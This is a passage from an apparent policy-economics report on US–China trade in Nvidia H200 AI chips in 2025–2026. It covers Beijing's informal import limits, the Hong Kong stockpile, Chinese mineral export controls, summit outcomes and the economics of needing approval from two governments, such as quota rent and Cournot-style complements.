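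The details of a quota would matter a great deal. Suppose officials required one domestic chip for every H200. A company that already planned to buy 50,000 Huawei chips could import 50,000 H200s at no extra cost, while a company that had built everything on Nvidia hardware would have to buy chips it might not use. If officials counted chips instead of computing power, a company could meet the quota with the cheapest domestic chips on sale. The American cap similarly ties China's allowance to the number of chips that American customers have received.

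The July plan may have made a formal ratio less necessary. If a company can use H200s only for training, it must run its finished models on other chips, and officials told companies to give priority to Chinese ones. The number of domestic chips the company buys then depends on demand for inference.

### Keeping the chips in Hong Kong

Beijing has also told companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. The August coverage by James, The Next Web and TechRepublic all relies on the Financial Times. The November reports of unshipped chips in Hong Kong are consistent with the instruction but don't confirm it, because slow import approvals would also cause chips to collect there.

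A chip can enter Hong Kong with only its American license because Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can then use the chip over a network.

Officials reportedly want to protect domestic chipmakers. Because an H200 can train a model as well in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen, the instruction probably protects them mainly by making foreign chips inconvenient to use. Hong Kong is short of power and data center space, and one person told the Financial Times that everyone needs the chips but "struggles to find a way to use them" there. Being outside the mainland also makes the chips harder to use for services that handle mainland customers' data, because Chinese law restricts sending that data across the border. That leaves more of this work for domestic hardware.

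### State-funded data centers

State buyers face much stricter treatment. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The instruction came before Trump's H200 decision, and there is no sign that Beijing has relaxed it since.

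The plans for the H200 kept this separation. In January, Bloomberg reported that China expected to admit the chip for commercial use but would bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from using it, according to The Decoder. MLex's *China to weigh AI gains with self-reliance, security* (2025) had predicted this kind of two-track policy a month earlier. The exclusion would cover some very large buyers, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, which are state-owned and run big cloud businesses. A separate December proposal would have barred H200 use in finance and energy, even at private companies.

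Universities appear to be at least a partial exception. Most Chinese universities are public, yet officials named university research as a use that might justify buying H200s. A university procurement notice of October 21, 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Such public documents are rare, and most of the other evidence comes from private conversations. The notice suggests the university saw no need to hide the purchase, but it does not show how the cards entered the country.

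### The debate inside China

Chinese commentators mostly accept that the H200 would speed up AI development, but they disagree about how much that is worth if it delays a Chinese replacement. In July 2025, an interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that the Nvidia chip then available to China was inadequate for training models with trillions of weights. (Wang and Delach, who describe the interview, call this chip the H200, but they probably mean the H20, because American controls still barred the H200 at the time.) *Securities Times*, a state-run financial newspaper, reported that chips such as the H100 and H200 were still preferable for heavy training.

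Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, thought China might admit the H200 because domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon. Analysts quoted by Feng thought limited imports could ease the shortage for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

*Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary easing could not restore trust in American supply. It added that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists and were becoming more than emergency substitutes. All About Industries' *Bullets with frosting* reports that several opinion articles called the H200 a "sugar-coated bullet," the phrase Mao Zedong used in 1949 to warn against the enticements of capitalists. The *People's Daily* interview also called for Chinese programming tools as an alternative to CUDA.

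Huang gave this camp some support. In July 2025 he told the state broadcaster China Central Television that Chinese companies would serve the market if Nvidia were absent, according to Yicai Global's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*. He was arguing for access, but someone who wants a Chinese chip industry could use the same prediction to argue for keeping Nvidia out.

The case for restricting foreign chips depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or short of chips. In December 2025, All About Industries reported that Huawei could not make enough of its 910C to meet demand and planned to double production to around 600,000 units in 2026. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, turning away an H200 leaves a Chinese developer with less computing power without winning Huawei another sale. The case for restriction then has to rest on longer-term effects.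 Chipmakers may build more factories if they expect a protected market, and engineers who have no alternative may put more work into Huawei's software. These effects are plausible but slow, and they justify limits on imports better than a complete ban.

The July plan looks like a compromise along these lines. It would have let in some foreign chips for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and kept inference for Chinese suppliers. Bargaining with Washington may also have mattered. In January, Reuters could not tell whether Beijing meant to protect its chipmakers, was still considering its options or wanted leverage in talks. Later evidence does not settle the question.

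### What informality gives officials and costs companies

Because the rules are unwritten, Chinese officials can easily change them. In January alone, they froze orders, then nearly banned the chips, then cleared more than 400,000 of them, all without repealing anything. They can also favor one company over another without explaining why. The Decoder suggests that the word "necessary" left them room to loosen the limits later if Chinese AI models fell behind.

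Keeping the limits informal also makes them harder for other countries to challenge. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit import quotas, with exceptions such as national security, and when China joined in 2001 it agreed to enforce only trade measures it had published. A challenger could cite a written cap on H200s, but the government can avoid discussing an unwritten one. In July, for example, a Chinese embassy spokesperson answered a question about the import plan with a general statement against politicizing technology. The United States is poorly placed to bring a case anyway because it has its own controls on the same chip.

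Beijing may at one point have planned written rules on how many advanced AI chips companies could buy from foreign makers, but none have appeared. In January, Nikkei Asia reported, citing two unnamed people, that the central government was drafting such rules. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026).

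The main problem for companies is that they can't plan. A developer has to commit to buildings, power and networks many months before it trains a model, and the right design depends on which chips it will have. Williams, in *Nvidia H200 China purchases face new Beijing limits*, points out that approval at officials' discretion can be slow, unpredictable and easy to tighten. A company that prepares for H200s may never receive them, but if it prepares for Huawei chips instead, a rival may get the H200s. Companies also have little to appeal against, since they may never receive a written refusal.

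Accounts differ on who bears the loss when Chinese officials refuse finished chips. In January, The Information reported that some Chinese server makers had already placed nonrefundable orders. Nvidia denied this and said it would never ask customers to pay for products they did not receive, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*. If Nvidia's account is right, the company bears most of the risk, because it has to make the chips and pay the American tariff on them before it knows whether Beijing will let them in.

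## What does China license for export, and how does it affect AI chips?

China requires export licenses for several materials, including gallium, germanium, antimony and seven of the 17 rare earths. AI chip factories and their equipment suppliers depend partly on these materials.

In October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced much wider rules that would also have covered some goods made outside China. It suspended them within a month as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but the ministry has extended it to January 10, 2027.

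### Where the materials enter chipmaking

An AI chip is mostly silicon and contains only traces of the licensed materials. Manufacturers grow a silicon-germanium alloy inside some of the processor's transistors to strain the silicon, which lets current flow more easily. Glassmakers also add germanium to the optical fibers that connect servers. Gallium mostly goes into other data center parts, such as lasers for short optical links and transistors for efficient power supplies. Antimony compounds make the plastics in electronics less flammable, and wafer makers add antimony to some silicon to change how it conducts.

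Rare earths matter more to the machines that make chips. The motors that position wafers need strong magnets, and dysprosium and terbium help neodymium magnets keep their strength when hot. Toolmakers line etching chambers with yttrium oxide because it resists the corrosive gas inside. Some rare earths also go into sputtering targets, blocks of material that a machine bombards to knock loose atoms, which then settle on the wafer as a thin film.

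A shortage would therefore affect AI chips slowly, as stocks ran down and parts wore out. It could still be hard to fix, because China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The best-documented disruptions in 2025 were at car factories.

### How MOFCOM decides an application

The exporter in China applies to MOFCOM with the sales contract, a technical description of the goods and a certificate naming the end user and end use. China's 2024 regulations on dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) give the ministry 45 working days to decide once it accepts an application. Cases with a major effect on national security go to the State Council, China's cabinet, and can take longer.

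Officials weigh national security and national interests, China's international obligations, the sensitivity of the goods, the destination, the buyer and the exporter's record. The term "national interests" is broad enough to justify refusing almost any application. The certificates also help Chinese officials learn which foreign factories depend on which materials.

MOFCOM has added these controls in layers and suspended only some of them:

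| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium rules (2023), antimony rules (2024) | Require a license for exports to any country | In force |
| Notice 46, clause 1 (December 2024) | Bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military use | In force |
| Notice 46, clause 2 (December 2024) | Refuses gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in principle | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
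| Rare earth rules (April 2025) | Require a license for seven rare earths, whatever the destination | In force |
| Notices 55–58, 61 and 62 (October 2025) | Add more materials, equipment, technology and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

American companies still need China to license their gallium purchases, because suspending clause 2 only removes the near-automatic refusal of licenses. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to military users stayed in place.

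### The October 2025 rules

Notice 61, the most ambitious of the October measures, required companies outside China to get a Chinese permit before sending certain goods from one foreign country to another (MOFCOM, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, 2025, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University). The goods were mainly rare earth magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets. A foreign-made item needed a permit if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value or if its maker had used specified Chinese rare earth technologies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The firm compared the notice to American rules on foreign-made goods. The usual American threshold for controlled content is 25% for most destinations.

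The value test is more likely to cover spare parts than whole machines or finished chips. Suppose a Dutch company ships a $2,000 replacement motor to TSMC in Taiwan, and the motor's magnets contain $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium and terbium. That is 0.5% of the motor's value, above the 0.1% threshold, so the company would need MOFCOM's permission. A complete $200 million lithography machine would need to contain $200,000 worth of these rare earths to reach the threshold, which is unlikely. A $27,000 H200 would need to contain $27 worth, far more than the traces in a chip.

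Sellers also had to give each buyer a declaration stating the share of Chinese rare earth content. A motor maker might buy magnets from a company that bought its metal from someone else, so working out that share could require tracing several layers of suppliers.

MOFCOM planned to refuse, in principle, exports to foreign military users, to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It promised case-by-case review for goods used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same review covered equipment and materials for making those chips, and research on AI with potential military uses. TSMC makes the H200 on a process well below 14 nanometers, so the Dutch motor would have fallen under this review. The memory threshold refers to flash storage, which has hundreds of layers of cells.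 The H200's high-bandwidth memory stacks far fewer chips and would not have met it.

The newsletter Geopolitechs called these thresholds almost identical to the American ones. That is fair for logic chips, but the 2022 American rule set its flash memory threshold at 128 layers. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the review would cover applications for every item China controls. If so, it would also have covered gallium and germanium.

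The companion notices were also broad. Notice 62 required licenses for rare earth technology itself, as CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* explains. Notice 55 covered artificial diamond and the wire saws made with it, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Manufacturers use these saws to slice crystals into wafers.

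Notice 61's controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, 2025, but MOFCOM suspended the notice on November 7. The controls never took effect, so nobody knows how strictly officials would have applied the case-by-case review.

### The truce and its extension

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Trump lowered tariffs in return for Chinese soybean purchases, a pause in rare earth controls and action on fentanyl ingredients. MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), suspended only the six October measures, until November 10, 2026, and left the April licensing of seven rare earths in place.

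The White House had described the deal more favorably, saying China would issue general licenses to supply American users, which would in practice remove its earlier controls. But U.S. officials were still complaining in September 2026 that rare earth deliveries fell short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). By contrast, Chinese customs figures reported by SunSirs (2026), a commodity data company, show that rare earth exports rose 12.9% in 2025 to 62,585 tons, despite plunging in April and May. That total includes large amounts of rare earths that never needed a license, so it is a poor measure of dysprosium or terbium exports.

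On November 9, 2026, one day before the suspension of the October measures was due to end, MOFCOM extended it to January 10. The ministry gave no other details, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported that on November 24 the ministry also extended the suspension of Notice 46's second clause, from November 28 to January 27.

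Neither set of controls has lapsed or been repealed. The law firm Pillsbury noted in 2025 that the legal framework remained intact during the pause and advised companies to keep tracking Chinese content in their supply chains. If the two governments reach no agreement by January 10, the October rules come back without China having to write new ones.

### China's own AI chips and technology

None of these notices requires a license to export a finished Chinese AI chip, such as one of Huawei's. China has required licenses to export some high-performance computers since 2015. That requirement might cover a large enough AI system, but it is not a control on AI chips themselves.

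Chinese companies need a license to transfer some AI technologies abroad. In August 2020, the government added several AI techniques to its catalogue of restricted technologies, including speech recognition and personalized recommendations based on data analysis. Commentators widely understood the change as a way to give Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok and its recommendation algorithm.

### What the 2026 summits settled

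Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. None of these meetings produced a published agreement on AI chips.

In Washington, the United States and China launched a dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed on an AI safety channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of their trade truce. *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) noted that Xi's written arrival statement did not mention a trade deal. China confirmed the substance in November, when its tariff commission said it was continuing a tariff suspension to carry out what the leaders had agreed in Washington, according to Xinhua's *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施*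 (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. Three days earlier, the U.S. Commerce Department had tightened its rules on AI chips in other countries, including chips that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), reports that Xi asked for better communication on trade and for AI to remain under human control.

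Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that Trump had taken a "very firm line," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story. He attributed a "paucity of orders" from China to its efforts to build its own chips. He reported no specific results on trade. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce ends.

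### Did minerals buy chip licenses?

The evidence that China used minerals to win chip licenses is fairly good for the H20 and weak for the H200. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and days later Washington required licenses for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the United States had not traded chips for rare earths. In July, after the administration said it would license the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip had been part of the deal over magnets, and Bessent called it a negotiating chip. China's commerce ministry said Washington had offered the approval on its own initiative.

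These accounts conflict. Members of Congress were attacking the decision, which gave American officials a reason to claim they had received something in return. But two cabinet secretaries publicly described a bargain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also lobbied Trump shortly before the decision, so minerals may have been only part of the reason.

The clearest exchange of concessions came that autumn and did not involve a chip license. On September 29, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. China announced its October measures ten days later. Under the truce, each government suspended its new rules for a year. China therefore seems to have won relief from an American export control through its mineral controls, but the exchange does not show that it won permission to buy a particular chip.

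Trump announced the H200 decision less than six weeks after the truce. He said he had told Xi about it and that Xi had responded positively, but he did not mention minerals in the announcement. The administration had other reasons to approve the sales, including the government's 25% share and the argument that China should stay dependent on American software.

The dates can't establish whether Washington granted the H200 licenses in exchange for minerals, because the two governments were taking so many trade measures that almost any chip decision would have come within weeks of a decision on minerals. Chip controls can also lead to mineral controls. On December 2, 2024, BIS tightened its chip controls, including those on high-bandwidth memory, and China issued Notice 46 the next day. That looks like retaliation, although the notice cites national security and nonproliferation. Showing that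 the licenses were granted in exchange for minerals would require evidence that Washington would otherwise have refused them, such as a written term or an official's account of the talks, and no such evidence is public.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 also fits the theory poorly. Chinese customs officials blocked the chip in January, about a month after Trump's announcement. Chinese negotiators may have wanted the option to buy the H200 without wanting to buy many. They may also have cared more about other controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China wanted the United States to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips.

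Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026 despite the threat of Chinese mineral controls. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) expressed "strong dissatisfaction," Ganglani reported, but it still extended the suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony eight days after the American announcement. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill. Beijing may also have been saving its leverage for the January deadline.

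## What happens to supply and prices when two governments must both agree?

When two governments must both permit a sale, the stricter one decides how many chips get through. Early in 2026 both governments held up H200 sales, and from about May China's limit was the tighter one. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, while sellers on the mainland were asking about three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier.

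### The tightest limit

Deliveries to the mainland can't exceed the smallest of four quantities:

deliveries ≤ min(demand, supply, U.S. licenses, Chinese approvals)

Suppose demand is 2,000,000 chips, meaning that companies would order that many at Nvidia's price and under the conditions both governments attach. Nvidia has 700,000 chips, Washington has licensed 580,000, and Beijing will admit 200,000. At most 200,000 can be delivered, even if Washington doubles its licenses. If Beijing instead drops its limit entirely, deliveries can rise to 580,000, the number Washington has licensed.

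These are the reported figures for the H200 in 2026:

| | Demand | Nvidia's supply | U.S. licenses | Chinese approvals | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | over 2,000,000 ordered | 700,000 in stock | none known | blocked at customs | both governments |
| February | few firm orders | no new figure | small amounts at most | over 400,000 | U.S. licenses or demand |
| May | no new figure | no new figure | 579,868 | none in effect | China |
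| July | no new figure | no new figure | 579,868 or more | under 200,000 planned | China |
| Early November | no new figure | about 600,000 in Hong Kong | 579,868 or more | about 10,000 each for several companies | China |

Nvidia told Chinese customers that it planned to start by shipping 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February, then open orders for new production in the second quarter, according to *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, a Reuters story on LexisNexis. If both governments had agreed in January, Nvidia's shipping schedule would have been the first limit on supply.

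In February, demand was weaker than the huge order book suggested. The Decoder reported that a source had told Reuters that Beijing's conditions were too restrictive and that customers weren't turning approvals into orders. Washington had licensed very little at that point, so it's hard to tell whether Beijing's conditions or the limited U.S. licensing mattered more.

The formula is hard to reconcile with reports from March and July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on March 17 that the company had licenses for many Chinese customers and purchase orders from many of them. Reuters' *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said Beijing had approved purchases by several companies. All four quantities were therefore above zero, yet Shepardson and Freifeld reported that in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security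 (BIS) still called exports to China "minimal." Companies may have had permission to buy the chips but not to bring them through customs.

The permits may also have gone to different companies. Suppose Washington licenses 75,000 chips for company A and none for company B, while Beijing approves 10,000 for A and 75,000 for B. Only 10,000 chips can arrive, because A can't use B's approval, even though the national totals are 75,000 and 85,000. The smaller national total is only an upper limit, and the actual number can be lower when the two governments favor different buyers.

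By May, the American limit was no longer the main constraint on supply. The four AMD allotments in the House committee's licensing record add up to 300,000 chips, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia. The U.S. government later approved more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, so the total has probably grown. Demand was also strong. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, according to a Reuters story, *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips*. That would buy more than 500,000 H200s at the official price, but ByteDance is known to have received about 10,000.

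AMD's chips need a separate calculation, and most of the numbers are missing. The reports of Chinese approvals concern Nvidia's H200. In its public response to the licensing record, quoted in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), AMD said that it complies with export law but gave no delivery figures.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Chips accumulate at whichever limit is tightest. Reuters asked Nvidia and the Chinese ministries about the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but none of them responded.

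The estimate slightly exceeds the number of chips licensed by May, by about 20,000 before adding those that had already entered the mainland. Licenses granted after May could easily cover the difference. But the estimate still implies that in under four months Nvidia had shipped nearly all the chips it was allowed to, while China was admitting almost none of them.

Nvidia's sales are much harder to reconcile with a stockpile of about 600,000 chips. The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say* gives a price of about $27,000 per chip, which would make the stockpile worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to October 25, enough to cover about 89,000 chips. That leaves more than 500,000 chips, worth $13.8 billion, with no matching sales.

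One possibility is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips in Nvidia's own warehouse would count as inventory. An August headline in The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, is consistent with this but doesn't establish where the chips were. Reuters reported in January that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, which Nvidia disputed. Advance payment would not rule this possibility out, because a company records it as a liability, not a sale, until it delivers the goods.

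Nvidia may instead have recorded the sales in another quarter, but the dates make this unlikely. Kessler described exports as minimal on July 14, less than two weeks before the previous quarter ended, and Reuters published its estimate less than two weeks after the October quarter closed. Nvidia would have had to sell more than five times as much in those two short periods as in the whole quarter between them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China in late August.

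The estimate could also be wrong. It is suspiciously close to the 579,868 chips that Washington had licensed, and someone in the trade may have passed on a rounded license total as a count of chips in storage. The House committee had not yet published the license figure, but sellers and buyers could have known it. No public evidence confirms this explanation or either of the other two.

Some of the chips may not be "awaiting shipment" either, since Beijing reportedly told companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland. Some may have been meant for Hong Kong, which can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so 600,000 could need up to 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. If the estimate is right and the chips lose their value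 evenly over five years, leaving them idle costs their owners about $270 million a month.

### What happened to prices

Chinese buyers who can't get official supplies can turn to resellers, whose prices give a rough idea of the shortage. The figures below are all for eight H200s, though the products differ:

| Date | Product | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2025 | Eight-chip module, expected official price | 1.5 million |
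| About the end of 2025 | Gray-market alternative | over 1.75 million |
| October 21, 2026 | Eight separate cards, at a university's purchase price | 3.5 million |
| End of October 2026 | Complete eight-chip server, asking price | over 6 million |

The gray-market premium was only about 17% at first. Early in 2026, while customs officials were holding chips at the border, resellers charged 50% more for servers than the official Chinese list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. By the end of October, the asking price was above 6 million yuan, which one person told Reuters was about three times the price a year earlier.

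That last figure is weak evidence for the size of the increase. It comes from one unnamed person, and EconoTimes notes that it was a quoted price that no one is confirmed to have paid. A complete server also includes processors, memory and other parts that a module lacks, so dividing 6 million by 1.5 million exaggerates the premium.

The university's price, from the October procurement notice, is better documented and is more than twice the official price per chip. The cards were the version of the H200 that plugs into an ordinary server, which is slower than the version in the eight-chip module. The buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, is on the U.S. Entity List, so the cards probably did not come through a licensed sale. The notice doesn't confirm that they arrived.

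Washington was still barring H200 sales to China a year before the 6-million-yuan quote, so the earlier price of roughly 2 million yuan was already a smuggler's price. The price tripled after Washington made sales legal. American licenses can't relieve a shortage on the mainland while Beijing keeps the chips out, which explains why the price didn't fall, but something else must have pushed it up.

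Washington doesn't license Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China, so Beijing's rules for the H200 don't apply to them directly. A server with the B300, a Blackwell chip, sold for about 4 million yuan on the Chinese black market around the end of 2025, and the price more than doubled in six months, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers, AsiaOne reported. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put the November price at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

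Blackwell prices rose even faster than H200 prices. Growing demand for computing power and tougher action against smugglers probably explain much of both increases. Beijing's limits may also have contributed to both, because a company that can't get an H200 may bid for a Blackwell server instead.

### Who captures the scarcity premium?

A limit on quantity creates quota rent, the extra profit that arises when scarcity pushes the price above what sellers would otherwise accept. If Q chips get through, users would pay P for each and the seller would accept C, then:

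quota rent = Q × (P − C)

ByteDance received 10,000 chips, enough for 1,250 servers. At the official price, the chips for each server cost 1.5 million yuan. If the rest of each server costs 500,000 yuan, which is a guess, the total is 2.5 billion yuan. At the unofficial asking price, the servers would cost 7.5 billion yuan. The difference, or rent, would be about 5 billion yuan, though the true figure is probably lower because few buyers may have paid the asking price.

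ByteDance gains by getting computing power far more cheaply than a rival without approval. It can't easily turn that gain into cash, because the American rules discourage resale within China.

When both governments must approve, the rent, or extra profit from limited supply, goes to whoever holds the scarcer permit. A company with a U.S. license for 75,000 chips and Chinese approval for 10,000 would pay nothing for a larger U.S. license, but it might pay a great deal for more Chinese approvals. Beijing is not known to charge for approvals. It could collect much of the rent by auctioning them, but it would then lose the power to choose which companies benefit and for what work.

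Nvidia seems to have charged less for the H200 than its customers would have paid. The official price of an H200 module was below the gray-market price and only about 25% above that of an H20 module, although the H200 performs about six times as well. No later official price is public, so Nvidia may have raised it since. Some of the demand that the two governments block also goes to other Nvidia products. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with U.S. export rules. Those orders had a list value above $35 billion, more than twice that of the Hong Kong stockpile.

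If importers declared the full $27,000 price, the 25% duty would bring the U.S. Treasury $6,750 a chip. That comes to about $600 million on the 89,000 chips that Nvidia's reported sales would cover, or about $4 billion if all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong went through the lawful route. Importers may declare less, so these are upper limits. As long as Beijing fixes how many chips enter, the duty has little effect on the mainland price, which depends on how scarce the chips are there. The duty mostly comes out of Nvidia's or the approved buyer's profit.

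Intermediaries collect the largest premium per chip, but part of it covers the cost of detours, middlemen and the risk of losing the goods. Reuters' sources said only small quantities were sold through this channel, but didn't give a number. Chinese chipmakers gain customers only if they have chips to spare, though those that are sold out may be able to charge more. Smaller Chinese developers without approvals lose the most, because they have to pay the unofficial price, settle for weaker chips or do without.

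Companies will spend money to win a permit this valuable. The economist Anne Krueger called such spending rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Her main example was import licensing. Where officials allot licenses by factory size, companies build factories they don't need. If anyone can compete for licenses, companies may together spend as much as the licenses are worth, and the country loses those resources as well as the trade it has blocked. Krueger estimated that rents equaled about 7% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licenses alone equaled about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

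Some behavior around the H200 may resemble what Krueger described. Nvidia's request for Tencent was nearly six times what BIS approved, and a domestic-purchase quota could leave companies with unwanted chips, much like Krueger's unneeded factories. But the lobbying that reporters have found is small compared with the money at stake. The $10 million push that CBS News described is less than half of 1% of one quarter's licensed sales. Krueger's extreme case also requires open competition, but only a few sellers and large buyers can compete for these permits.

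### Two owners who can each say no

Economists have a theory for goods that need several owners' consent. In 1838, Antoine Augustin Cournot considered brass, which is made from copper and zinc. If one company owned all the copper and another owned all the zinc, each would raise its price without considering the sales the other would lose. Brass would end up more expensive than if one monopolist owned both metals.

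The same thing can happen with chips if each government charges a fee. Suppose China would buy 1,200,000 chips with no fees, and each $1,000 in fees per chip cuts that number by 20,000. A single government that wanted as much revenue as possible would charge $30,000 per chip. China would then buy 600,000 chips, and the government would earn $18 billion.

If two governments set fees separately, each earns the most by charging half the difference between the other's fee and $60,000, the total fee at which sales stop. They settle at $20,000 each, so the total fee rises to $40,000 and sales fall to 400,000 chips. Each government earns $8 billion. Their combined $16 billion is less than one of them could have collected alone, and buyers get fewer chips. With n fee-setters and this kind of demand, sales fall to 1/(n + 1) of the quantity that buyers would take with no fees.

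James Buchanan and Yong Yoon developed this argument in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), using the example of a parking lot whose users need permission from more than one owner. They treated the resulting underuse as the mirror image of overuse on common land. Hundreds of thousands of idle H200s would look a lot like that underuse.

But a buyer pays both governments' fees, while only the stricter of two quotas limits sales. In the example, two fees of $30,000 would end all sales, but two quotas of 600,000 would still let 600,000 chips through. The two governments mostly limit quantities, so the looser limit usually doesn't raise the price buyers pay. Cournot's argument applies better to the conditions attached to each permit. American testing and duties make a chip more expensive, and Beijing's restrictions on how companies use it make it less valuable. A buyer has to accept all of these conditions,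 and together they may deter a purchase that both governments have approved.

The theory also assumes that the owners want revenue. Cournot's metal companies would both earn more if they coordinated, so they have a reason to make a deal. U.S. officials want to preserve an American lead and Chinese officials want to build up China's own chipmakers, so both may see an unsold chip as a success. If the two governments did coordinate, they might well agree to allow fewer chip sales.

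### How one government might respond to the other

Suppose Washington wants China to import 500,000 chips and Beijing wants 200,000. Neither government can do better than to set its limit at the number it wants, as long as that number doesn't depend on what the other does. Washington can't get more chips into China by licensing more than 500,000, because Beijing stops imports at 200,000. Beijing already gets the number it wants, and a lower limit would take it further from that goal.

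In practice, China's decisions on chip imports probably depend partly on American licensing. Chinese officials met technology companies within two days of each American step toward allowing H200 sales. The officials may have feared that an abundant American supply would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, in which case more American licenses would lead to tighter Chinese limits. They may also have wanted leverage in other talks.

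When one government has the tighter limit, the other can also approve many chips without conceding much. Beijing gave up little when it cleared 400,000 chips in January, because Washington had licensed almost none. By May, Beijing's limit was the tighter one, so Washington conceded little with its 579,868 licenses. It could satisfy Nvidia and still tell Congress that very few chips had left. A large approval from either government is therefore poor evidence of how many chips it would allow if the other stopped objecting.

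Washington could find it harder to respond the next time Beijing loosens its import limits. Until now, slow production, shipping and licensing have given American officials time to react to a change in Chinese policy. If 600,000 licensed chips really are in Hong Kong, Beijing could admit three times its July ceiling without waiting for Nvidia to make or ship any more. BIS could threaten to withhold future licenses, but it would have much less control over chips that had already left the United States.

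## How have the licenses changed the position of chip vendors?

Nvidia got 13% of its revenue from China in the year before the 2025 restrictions. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, licensed chips for China brought in about 2% of its revenue, and the company now leaves those sales out of its forecasts. AMD has American licenses for about 300,000 chips, but no delivery figures are public. Chinese chipmakers have picked up many of the customers the American companies lost, but they don't have enough factory capacity and memory to serve them all.

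### China's place in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia has reported its Chinese business in different ways over time, so these figures show only the rough trend:

| Period | What the figure covers | Revenue | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 26, 2025 | All products billed to China and Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | 13% |
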